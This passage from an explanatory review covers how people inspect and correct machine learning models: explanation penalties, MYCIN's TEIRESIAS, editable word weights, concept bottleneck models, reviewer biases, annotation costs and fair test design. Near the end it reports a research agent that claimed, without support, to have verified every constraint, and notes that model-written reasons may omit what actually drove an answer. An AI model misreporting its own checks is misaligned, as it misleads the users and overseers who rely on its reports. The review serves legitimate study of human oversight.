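Each penalty did best on the explanation it used in training. A reviewer who checked the RRR network with input gradients would conclude that the patches no longer mattered, while one who used LIME would still see them highlighted. The RRR network was as accurate as one that had never seen a patch, so the patches probably mattered less than LIME indicated. The RRR-G network had the cleanest Grad-CAM maps but was still more than ten percentage points less accurate. Clean heat maps don't prove that a correction has worked. Developers need to change the marked feature in new cases and see whether the predictions change.

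On the skin photographs, most of these scores fell but accuracy did not rise. Friedrich and colleagues treat the lower scores as evidence that the corrections were useful, which is too generous where the score measures the same thing that training minimised.

An unfaithful explanation can also keep reviewers from making the correction. In one example, test accuracy showed that patches were misleading an uncorrected digit network, but the network's Grad-CAM map did not highlight the patch, so a reviewer who saw the map would have had no error to mark.

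### Corrections that no person made

In most of these experiments, software supplied the corrections, using the known locations of the patches or an exact outline of each person. The crowd workers who deleted words are the main exception, and their task was easy because anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with religion. Teso and Kersting assumed that corrections were always right and complete, and suggested giving counterexamples less weight if the corrections might not be.

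Friedrich and colleagues tested how the methods cope with worse feedback by giving them marks that covered only part of the patch, or that were arbitrary. The table shows the change in accuracy on the digits, in percentage points, compared with no correction:

| Method | Correct marks | Incomplete marks | Arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |
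| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |

Incomplete marks hardly weakened RRR, but they removed two thirds of the benefit of counterexamples, because the copies still contained part of the original patch. Arbitrary marks did serious damage with RBR, so a careless reviewer could leave the model worse than before. CDEP improved the network almost as much with arbitrary marks as with correct ones, so its gain on the digits depended little on the reviewer's knowledge.

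## Models whose reasoning people can edit

Retraining a model on marked features corrects it only indirectly, because nobody knows how the model will respond until training ends. Some models instead make decisions using parts that people can read, such as rules, word weights or named concepts. A reviewer can edit one of these parts to change the decision directly. An explanation that shows these parts is largely faithful by construction, because they produce the decision.

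### Adding a rule to a medical expert system

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, used if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program with which an expert could trace a wrong conclusion back through the rules and repair them in English. In the published example, MYCIN had named two likely bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The repair went as follows:

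1. The expert reported that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a *Proteus* species, were missing.
2. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184. It applies to rod-shaped bacteria with certain lab results if their category is unknown, and gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*.
3. The expert accepted the rule but rejected its first condition in this case. MYCIN should have worked out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.
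4. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established the family, and marked the condition that had stopped each one. The expert agreed that neither should have applied, so a rule had to be missing.
5. The expert typed a new rule: if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae.
6. TEIRESIAS turned the rule into code and back into English. It had misread the two conditions as four, and the expert corrected them.
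7. TEIRESIAS added the rule and ran the case again.

All three errors disappeared. With the family known, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that depended on the family now identified the two missing bacteria.

An expert asked to list all the knowledge MYCIN needed might never have thought of this rule. Davis argues that it is much easier to answer a narrower question: given this mistake, and all the facts and rules behind it, what do you know that is missing from the program? The expert can also answer with a new reason. The loan officer in the opening example could have added a rule that defaults during an illness count for less if the applicant has paid on time since. Teso and Kersting's method had no way to add such a reason. A rule-based system would still need "illness" as a concept before anyone could write the rule.

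The example favours the method because Davis created the fault by deleting a rule, so one new rule was certain to be enough. The expert in the program's log is "Dr. Davis", so the developer of TEIRESIAS found the gap himself. The method works better for a nearly finished set of rules than for one with whole areas missing. It also works better for consultation in medicine or finance than for recognising speech or images, where experts can't put much of what they do into rules.

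TEIRESIAS also compared each new rule with existing ones. Existing rules about the bacteria's family that mentioned the infection and the site usually also mentioned how the bacteria had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding this as a third condition and filled in this patient's answer, the gastrointestinal tract. Using that answer guaranteed that the rule would work for this patient but may have made it too narrow for others. If the existing rules were wrong or atypical, such suggestions would encourage the expert to repeat their faults.

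### Adjusting the weight of a word

People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, but they can also edit what a program has learned from data. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015), which looks like an email program and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. For each message, it shows which words and folder sizes led to the prediction. A separate chart lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words, drag a bar up or down, and undo any change.

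The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which multiplies the evidence from each word. The probability of word w in folder c is:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) ÷ (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Normally p is 1, which keeps a word that has never occurred from getting a probability of zero, but users can change p by dragging a bar.

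Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in each folder. "Stanley" occurs four times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. Its probability is (1 + 4) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.10 for hockey and (1 + 0) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.02 for baseball, so one "Stanley" multiplies the odds of hockey by five. If the user drags the hockey bar up to raise p from 1 to 11, the hockey probability becomes (11 + 4) ÷ (20 + 40) = 0.25, and the word multiplies the odds by 12.5. The larger denominator also lowers the hockey probability of the other nine words by a sixth, so a message that contains only those words becomes less likely to land in the hockey folder, even though the user didn't adjust them.

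In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label up to 1,185 more. One group used the full program, while the other saw no explanations and could only label messages.

| | Explanations and word editing | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
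| Participants | 40 | 37 |
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 after retraining on the labels with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit words ended up with better classifiers and needed fewer actions. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 8.2, including most of the program's original ten.

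In the fifth row of results, the label-only group did better. During the session, its classifier could use only ten words at a time. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained it afterwards with every word in the labelled messages, its F1 rose to 0.94, higher than the editing group reached by either measure. The retraining ignored the word edits, so this row mainly compares the label-only group's 182 labels with the editing group's 47. With half an hour and plenty of messages, the best approach would have been to label them and let the classifier use every word. But nobody could read a chart of every word, which is why EluciDebug kept the list short. Editing has the advantage when there are few messages to label. After equal numbers of actions, the label-only group was never ahead.

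The editing group scored 52% higher on the test of understanding, which asked why a classifier would sort certain messages as it did. But they could see a chart of the important words while they answered. Even so, they averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on questions about folder size, which the program had explained to them for every message.

### Concept bottleneck models

A single pixel means nothing to a reviewer, so an editable image model needs parts of another kind. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model in two. The first half, g, takes an image x and predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour". The second half, f, sees only those concepts and predicts the answer:

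ŷ = f(ĉ), where ĉ = g(x)

Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, and f is this weighted sum, with invented numbers:

grade = 0.5 × joint narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification

For one patient, g predicts 2 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 1 for calcification. The grade is 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the supposed spurs are an artefact of the image. Without retraining the model, the radiologist sets spurs to 0, and the grade falls to 1.2, which rounds to 1.

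The radiologist has fixed this patient's grade but not the model. Its first half, g, still mistakes such artefacts for spurs, and developers would have to store the corrected concept and retrain g on it to prevent the same mistake with the next patient. A radiologist who thinks calcification counts for too much could change the model itself by lowering that concept's weight from 0.2 to 0.1, which would change the grade of every patient with calcification. Rule 383, which the expert added to MYCIN, and the edited word weights in EluciDebug also changed the model itself. Most experiments with concept bottlenecks test only corrections to individual cases.

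These models also change which skills a reviewer needs. Many people can see the colour of a bird's wing but can't name the species. Such a person may be worse than the model at identifying the species and still be able to correct it, if they are better at recognising concepts such as wing colour.

### What correcting a concept gains

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. They trained the two halves in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concepts g predicts. Joint training adjusts both halves together, so the concepts can shift to suit the answer. The table compares them with a standard network that ignores concepts. Knee error is the root mean square error in grades.

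| Model | Knee error | Birds misnamed | Birds misnamed on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by between two and seven percentage points. The last column shows results from a test in which each species had appeared against its own kind of background in training, and the researchers then shuffled the backgrounds. The concept models relied less on the background, because species that share a wing colour had appeared against many backgrounds.

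Correcting two concepts per knee reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts. Software, not a person, made these corrections by looking up the true values in the dataset.

For the knees, those values came mostly from one radiologist's reading, so Koh and colleagues see a hint that one radiologist and the model could outperform either alone. The bird results are more flattering because each correction revealed something about the answer. The researchers had given every bird of a species the same concept values by majority vote, so a "corrected" wing colour was the typical colour for the right species, even if the photograph showed a different one.

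*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a similar problem. In its system, the bottleneck is a written caption, and a text classifier decides from the caption alone. For the 20 classes of flower photographs that the system most often got wrong, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8%. But the added concept was the top-ranked one for the correct class, so a reviewer would have to know the class already to make that edit reliably, and could then correct the answer directly.

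### Concepts that carry other information

A correction can fail if the value labelled "bone spurs" also carries other information. A network that gives a probability for each concept can use small differences, such as 0.81 instead of 0.87, to encode details of the image that improve f's prediction but are unrelated to spurs. Researchers call this leakage. The label is then only partly accurate, and a reviewer who overwrites the value also deletes the hidden information.

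Koh and colleagues found that replacing predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased error on the knee task in a joint model whose training put very little weight on getting the concepts right. They attribute this to concepts that had drifted from their intended meaning. Independent training did slightly worse than the other two methods before any correction, but did best once all ten concepts were corrected.

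One remedy is to allow each concept only the values yes and no, which leaves little room for other information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models reach high accuracy once most concepts are correct, but their accuracy starts far lower and rises slowly over the first few corrections. The paper's own method keeps graded values and penalizes surplus information during training. Its accuracy rose with each additional group of corrected concepts. Again, the corrections were the true values from the dataset. Reviewers are unlikely to correct most of a long list, so gains from the first few corrections matter most.

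### When people make the corrections

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on 705 people in two studies. In the first, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with help from a model that used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Each person saw ten emails and never learned the correct answers. The model got eight of the ten right. People were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. Those who could change the concepts and see how the answer changed also scored 83%. The three groups with AI help did not differ significantly.

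When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. The overall figures imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the emails that the model classified correctly. So the concepts helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones, which few explanations in earlier experiments did.

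The model was slightly better than people working alone on these emails, so this study did not test a weaker AI. The second study used photographs of two sparrow species, which people knew less about but whose concepts were easier to see. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that the models improved accuracy only if people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them. People reviewing a weaker AI may often not find the task difficult, since they tend to be good at it already. Bogani and colleagues also warn that wrongly detected concepts may undermine trust in the model, and a weaker AI is likely to produce more of them.

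People edit a model's reasoning to experiment as well as to correct errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts split their edits almost evenly between fixing errors and adjusting features. They edited less over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved. Lay people edited more when the model was inaccurate. A developer who stored every edit as a correction would therefore include many that were only experiments.

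### Programs built from demonstrations

Recent systems can write the editable parts themselves. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes an editable program for a soccer tactic. A player wearing a mixed-reality headset acts out the tactic with virtual teammates and opponents while explaining it aloud. A vision-language model turns the recording into a program of actions and conditions, such as "if the lane to the goal is clear, shoot".

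The player then inspects the program as a flow diagram and as an avatar that carries out the tactic, with a spoken reason for each step. The player can mark a box in the diagram or a spot on the field and say what is wrong, and the language model rewrites the program. This is less direct than dragging a bar, because the language model has to interpret the request and may change something else.

Twenty competitive players without a programming background tried the system, and 16 gave one round of feedback. Completeness, the share of a player's own flow diagram that also appeared in the program's, rose by 16.68% on average. Correctness, which players scored by watching the avatar, rose by 6.87%, which was not statistically significant.

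The completeness figure covers only 12 of the 20 players. If the other eight players' programs did not change, the average gain across all 20 would be about 10%. Players drew their own diagrams after seeing the system's diagrams from before and after the feedback, which may have influenced what they drew.

Seven players saw no improvement on either measure. Four of their programs got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system did not show the player which condition it was. Two players wanted to correct the curve of a run, but the available actions could not express a curved path. In two cases the language model deleted steps that the player wanted to keep. One player had ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the repaired program stopped at that point. Five of the 20 players also found that the diagrams became hard to read as they grew.

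### A robot that names what it needs to learn

In these systems the reviewer has to notice what is wrong. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot points to the likely gap instead. A robot arm learns from people's demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee across a table. It scores each possible movement with a weighted sum of four features: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

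If people keep the cup upright in every demonstration but pass the laptop at widely varying distances, the software can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant to them or they were too busy with the cup to think about it. It therefore looks for features that vary about as much in people's demonstrations as in simulated ones that ignore those features. It then fills in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations. The robot relearns the laptop's weight from the old and new demonstrations together, so the person doesn't edit the weight directly.

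Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. When the robot first gave them a sentence naming the feature that needed work, their demonstrations raised its normalised reward, a score for how well its movements matched the stated goals, by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched it perform the task. People who only watched often misidentified that feature.

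Much of the gain came from how the software used the new demonstrations. After the robot named the laptop, the software gave them more weight as evidence about the laptop and less as evidence about everything else. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The sentence was useful partly because it justified the weighting, since people could be expected to attend to the feature it named. The sentence always named the right feature, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the robot picks the wrong one. People found the task no less demanding with the sentence, and as many preferred watching the robot first as preferred the sentence.

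### What readable parts leave out

A model that can use only named concepts can't use anything its developers didn't name. If a knee model has no concept for a recent injury, the radiologist has nowhere to enter one. Developers can let the network pass some information from the image directly to the answer, which recovers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. But as Koh and colleagues point out, this direct route may also respond to bone spurs, so setting spurs to 0 would no longer remove their whole effect. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training data, though these labels can reduce the amount of data the model needs. On the knee task, a concept model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

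Accurate edits can also turn right answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied concept edits to every image in two large test sets. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on everyday images and from 76.46% to 83.16% on birds. On the birds, the edits corrected 60.67% of the wrong answers but made 9.92% of the right ones wrong, which is about 14 answers corrected and eight made wrong per 100 photographs. The researchers had already chosen mild edits to limit these errors. A reviewer who edited only doubtful cases would probably cause fewer.

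An edit to the model itself can cause errors in cases that the reviewer never sees. TEIRESIAS reran only the case that had been misdiagnosed, and Davis lists a new rule's effect on the other rules as a difficult problem that the work had considered only briefly. Developers can now run an edited model on thousands of stored cases and list every decision that changes. This takes little computing, but a person who knows the task still has to judge whether each change is an improvement.

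## How good people's corrections are

A loan officer who predicts repayment better than a model may still be bad at identifying what is wrong with it. Correcting the model's explanation takes more than the knowledge of applicants needed to judge one of them. The officer must also decide how much an input should count, often for applicants they have never seen. Experiments have found several ways such corrections go wrong.

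### Anchoring

Seeing an AI's answer first can shift a person's judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring, so that their correction partly repeats the model's answer. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations add to this effect. They asked 36 crowd workers to teach a model to predict whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve workers saw only each person's details, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the details, the prediction and a chart of the five most influential features.

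Every participant practised on 20 cases with known answers. They then labelled 20 cases for a new model, which began at 50–55% accuracy, and 20 for a model already trained on 200 correct labels. Both models retrained after every label.

| What people saw | Agreed with new model | Labels right | Agreed with trained model | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 55.0% | 66.7% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
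| Prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

People agreed with the model more often when they saw more of its output. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing an explanation improved the labels of people who had done well during practice, but made those who had done badly more likely to accept wrong predictions. The groups had only 12 people each, but the result fits the earlier finding that explanations help people notice errors only if they have relevant knowledge. People reviewing a weaker AI should mostly benefit from explanations, except on the kinds of cases they know least about.

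The three groups' models ended up about equally accurate. But the software learned only from the labels and ignored what people wrote about the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much that feedback could have helped.

Anchoring is also hard to tell apart from learning. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations sometimes gave labels closer to the model's, and one participant said the explanations had helped improve the labelling rules. Participants had no correct labels to check against, so they could have been learning from the model or copying its mistakes.

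### The effort of objecting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of greenhouse gas emissions, but that the researchers had chosen. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and the others could reject it without correcting it.

People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues present this as a drawback of the extra work, yet overall accuracy was slightly higher in that group (68% against 66%), and the difference disappeared once they controlled for other factors. The extra work evidently made people less willing to reject figures but no less accurate overall. A developer who mainly wants to find errors could let reviewers reject an output first and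 ask for the correction later.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the task's definitions, even though those rules were on the screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

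### The order of cases

A reviewer who sees a run of failures early in a session might distrust the model for the rest of it. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) looked for such order effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box around the region that had supposedly led a fictitious model to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

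In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images in one session. The model was right on 60% of the images for every group, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. Participants' boxes covered 76%, 76% and 75% of the true face area in the three groups, respectively. Pesenti and colleagues found one clear order effect, on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. On these images, the boxes of people who had seen most of the failures early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. Image difficulty had a much larger effect. Participants' boxes covered 88% of the face area on easy images and 62% on difficult ones.

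In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited while the model supposedly learned from everyone's feedback, and all groups saw the same images in the second session. In that session, all three groups covered 78% of the face area, and they did not differ significantly in their agreement with the model or their trust in it. On images with wrong boxes, coverage was 68% in the group that had started with the 40% model and 70% in the group that had started with the 80% model, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

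Beck and colleagues also found that whether people first saw three right or three wrong figures had no effect on how they judged the next seven. An earlier study by Nourani and colleagues found that early successes made people rely too much on an AI, but its participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the system. The order of cases seems to be a minor problem when people can check each one by looking at it. It could matter more for a loan officer, who has to weigh reasons and can't see the right answer.

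### Trust after giving feedback

Correcting a system can make people trust it less, according to *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). In the experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time. Some corrected the detector's boxes and believed it would learn from their corrections. Others only marked each result right or wrong, for researchers to read later. Those who made corrections trusted the detector less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, even when it improved between rounds. The effects were modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

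The two groups differed in what they did and in whether they expected the detector to learn. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these factors in an experiment with 107 people. Expecting the detector to learn made no difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the detector had changed over time, but the effect on estimated accuracy just missed significance, and there was no significant effect on trust. The abstract nevertheless reports that feedback lowered both estimated accuracy and trust, which was the 2020 result. The data for two of the four groups also came from 2020, so the experiment isn't an independent confirmation of that result.

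The 2026 paper also compared three levels of feedback on a different task. A classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had counted most. The researchers had sabotaged it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. One group reviewed the results with no suggestion that the system would learn from their feedback. A second group corrected its decisions and rated the relevance of its words, and a third also changed the words. The level of feedback had no significant effect on how much people trusted the system, how accurate they thought it was or how relevant they found its words. This was true among 144 crowd workers and again among 94 students.

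Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. A face is either in the box or it isn't, so correcting a box feels like cleaning up after a faulty system. People can reasonably disagree about the five most relevant words, so changing them may feel like teaching the system to think as they do. This is still a hypothesis, because the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the text classifier giving reasons while the face detector gave only locations. If the hypothesis is right, people reviewing a weaker AI may come to distrust it too much, because many of its errors will be obvious to them. That would do harm if they began to reject its right answers too.

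In both text experiments, people believed that the classifier had become more accurate over the three rounds, although it had not changed. A reviewer's impression that corrections are working is therefore poor evidence that they are.

### Disagreement between reviewers

Two people who are better than the AI may correct it differently. In the emissions experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A company that collects corrections mainly from staff who like its AI may miss errors that others would report.

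One remedy is to have several people judge each case. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), two annotators independently judged each explanation of a software bug, and a third joined the discussion if they disagreed or one was unsure. They could compare the explanation with the developer's fix, which someone reviewing a new decision doesn't have.

Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers may overstate the quality of their labels when everyone has seen the same AI suggestion, because they may all have followed the same mistake. Having some reviewers judge the case before they see the model's answer would help reveal such mistakes.

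### Corrections that follow intuition

Reviewers may agree with each other and still be wrong about what predicts the outcome. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "fit" predicted negative reviews of car products, because buyers tend to mention fit only when a part doesn't fit. "Problems" predicted positive reviews, probably because satisfied buyers write that they had none. Both words were also predictive in new reviews from the same product category, so they were not accidents of the training data. A reviewer who marked them as irrelevant would remove useful evidence.

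In an experiment with 300 people, Qu and colleagues tested ways of explaining such words. People could correctly judge a word's direction from a chart alone, which showed how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, but they did not find the chart helpful or trustworthy. They did best when the chart came with example reviews or common phrases. Before deleting a word, people should see how often it appears in positive and negative reviews and how it is used.

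Another mistake is to generalise from one case. *Orbit* (2024), a paper on designing ranking systems, describes research in which people chose features for a model based on a single observation, a problem known as the "local decision pitfall". For example, a loan officer who meets an applicant who defaulted because of illness might ask for defaults to count less for everyone. *Orbit* addresses this by showing results for both individual examples and the whole dataset.

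Reviewers also want to make corrections that the software can't use. In the experiment by Ghai and colleagues, participants asked to change a feature's weight in 81 comments, and to remove, reverse or add a feature in 28. Another ten comments were about combinations of features, such as years of education mattering less above a certain age. CAIPI and the penalty methods only let a reviewer mark a feature as irrelevant, so a reviewer who thinks a feature counts slightly too much must either mark it as irrelevant or leave it uncorrected.

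### The cost of a correction

Time spent on explanations could go into labelling more cases. *ER-Test* (2022) timed crowd workers on sentences from film reviews. On average, they took 141 seconds to label a sentence as positive or negative, 110 seconds to highlight the words supporting a label they had been given, and 263 seconds to do both. *LEAN-LIFE* (2020) also found that a label with an explanation took twice as long as a label alone. Judging a longer explanation takes more time. In the program repair study, people took an average of 183 seconds to judge each bug explanation.

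*ER-Test* used these times to estimate how much annotation each time budget would buy, and trained a language model on the result. The table shows accuracy on film reviews from a different dataset:

| Extra annotation time | Labels only | Highlights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 30 minutes | 86.2% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 5 hours | 87.5% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| 24 hours | 87.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
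| 48 hours | 89.7% | 88.2% | 89.8% |

*ER-Test* concludes from other datasets that half an hour of highlighting is about as useful as 24 hours of labelling. In this table the two are also about equal, but only because neither improved the model. Most of the differences are within the variation between training runs. Workers who only added highlights would also have run out of sentences after about 31 hours, because they were given 1,000 that already had labels.

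Other comparisons favour explanations more clearly. *LEAN-LIFE* and *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (2020) both report that answers with explanations produced better models than answers alone for the same annotation time. *Machine Learning from Explanations* estimates that labelling an image costs 1.2 cents and marking its important region costs 3.6 cents, and reports that explanations reduce the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten. If each image needs both, it costs 4.8 cents, so explanations save money only when they reduce the number of images by more than a factor of four. But in the email experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, half an hour of labelling produced the better classifier once the classifier could use every word.

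In most of these studies, people wrote explanations from scratch. Correcting a model's explanation may be quicker, because reviewers only have to mark what is wrong, but it also exposes them to anchoring. Ready-made lists of positive and negative words may also be good enough. When *ER-Test* used them instead of the highlights, the model often did about as well on unfamiliar reviews.

### What a fair test needs

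A test of the whole process, from explanation to corrected model, has to meet four conditions:

- **Real reviewers.** Software that marks the exact location of a planted patch makes none of the mistakes described above.
- **A label-only group with equal time.** Without it, a gain from correcting explanations may only reflect the extra work.
- **New data from real use.** With highlights for every training sentence, the best-performing type of penalty in *ER-Test* left accuracy on the original kind of review at about 94%, but in one version raised it from 89.8% to 95.5% on longer film reviews. A test on familiar data would have missed the benefit.
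- **Separate measures of the decision, the explanation and the reviewer.** Otherwise nobody can tell whether a failure came from a bad correction or from software that made poor use of a good one.

| Study | Real reviewers | Label-only group, equal time | New data | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues (deleting words) | Yes | No | Yes, web pages | Decisions |
| Kulesza and colleagues (editing word weights) | Yes | Yes | No | Decisions, reviewers' understanding |
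| Ghai and colleagues | Yes, but only their labels changed the model | Equal cases, not equal time | No | Decisions, explanation ratings, reviewers' accuracy |
| *ER-Test* | People highlighted words without seeing the model's explanation | Yes, from estimated times | Other public datasets | Decisions |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Yes | No | No real model | Reviewers' accuracy, agreement and trust |
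| Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) | Yes | No | No model update | Reviewers' perceptions and trust |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. Kulesza and colleagues come close, but their test messages came from the same kind of source as the training messages. Ribeiro and colleagues used new data but did not test what the same workers could have achieved by labelling.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) shows how to measure people's judgments of a prediction separately from their judgments of its explanation. Its participants reviewed predictions of whether a shot would score a goal. They rated the prediction, rated the explanation in a separate part of the form, and then picked out any features the model had used wrongly. Developers can also record reviewers' over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as Beck and colleagues did, and check the explanation by changing the marked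 feature after retraining.

A bank could run such a test by randomly splitting loan officers into two groups and giving each group the same number of hours. One group would only label past applications, and the other would also correct the model's explanations. Developers would retrain a copy of the model on each group's work and compare the copies on later applicants. The bank would have to lend to some applicants that a copy would refuse, to learn whether they repay.

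## Checking and correcting the written reasons of language models

A language model can write reasons for its own answer. Suppose a bank gives applicants' files to a general-purpose language model, which recommends refusing a loan and adds, "Debt payments take up 52% of income, the March statement shows an unpaid bill, and the applicant appears overstretched." The model generated these reasons as text, like the recommendation, and no separate method such as SHAP computed them. They would read just as well if the refusal were wrong, and they may leave out whatever actually led to the recommendation.

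Some models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can also write an explanation after its answer is fixed. Users often see neither in full. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries of their models' traces.

### Reasons that a reviewer can check

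The loan officer can check some reasons against something outside the model, but can only ask whether others sound plausible:

| Reason | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "The March statement shows an unpaid bill" | Open the statement | The applicant paid in April |
| "Debt payments take up 52% of income" | Divide 1,040 by 2,000 | The income figure is out of date |
| "The program passes its tests" (for a model that writes code) | Run the tests | Cases that the tests don't cover |
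| "The applicant appears overstretched" | No direct check | – |

A successful check shows only that the stated reason is true. The bill given as the reason for a refusal may be real even if the refusal is wrong, so most such reasons don't provide the verification that Fok and Weld have in mind.

A model may also write that it has checked something when it hasn't. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent (a language model that works through many steps by itself) that was asked to find the title of an essay. The agent found the right title but also wrote, without support, that it had independently verified every constraint. Many of the AI judges tested on this case reported no errors, apparently because the final answer was correct.

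### Arguments and quotations about long texts

In 2022, two research groups tested whether written help lets people answer questions about stories they don't have time to read. Both used stories of about 5,000 words from the same collection, but their results seem to conflict.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story. Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw short passages from it that supported each answer, and a third condition added a written argument for each answer. Workers did best with the story and the passages, and worst with the story alone. Adding arguments to the passages brought no clear benefit.

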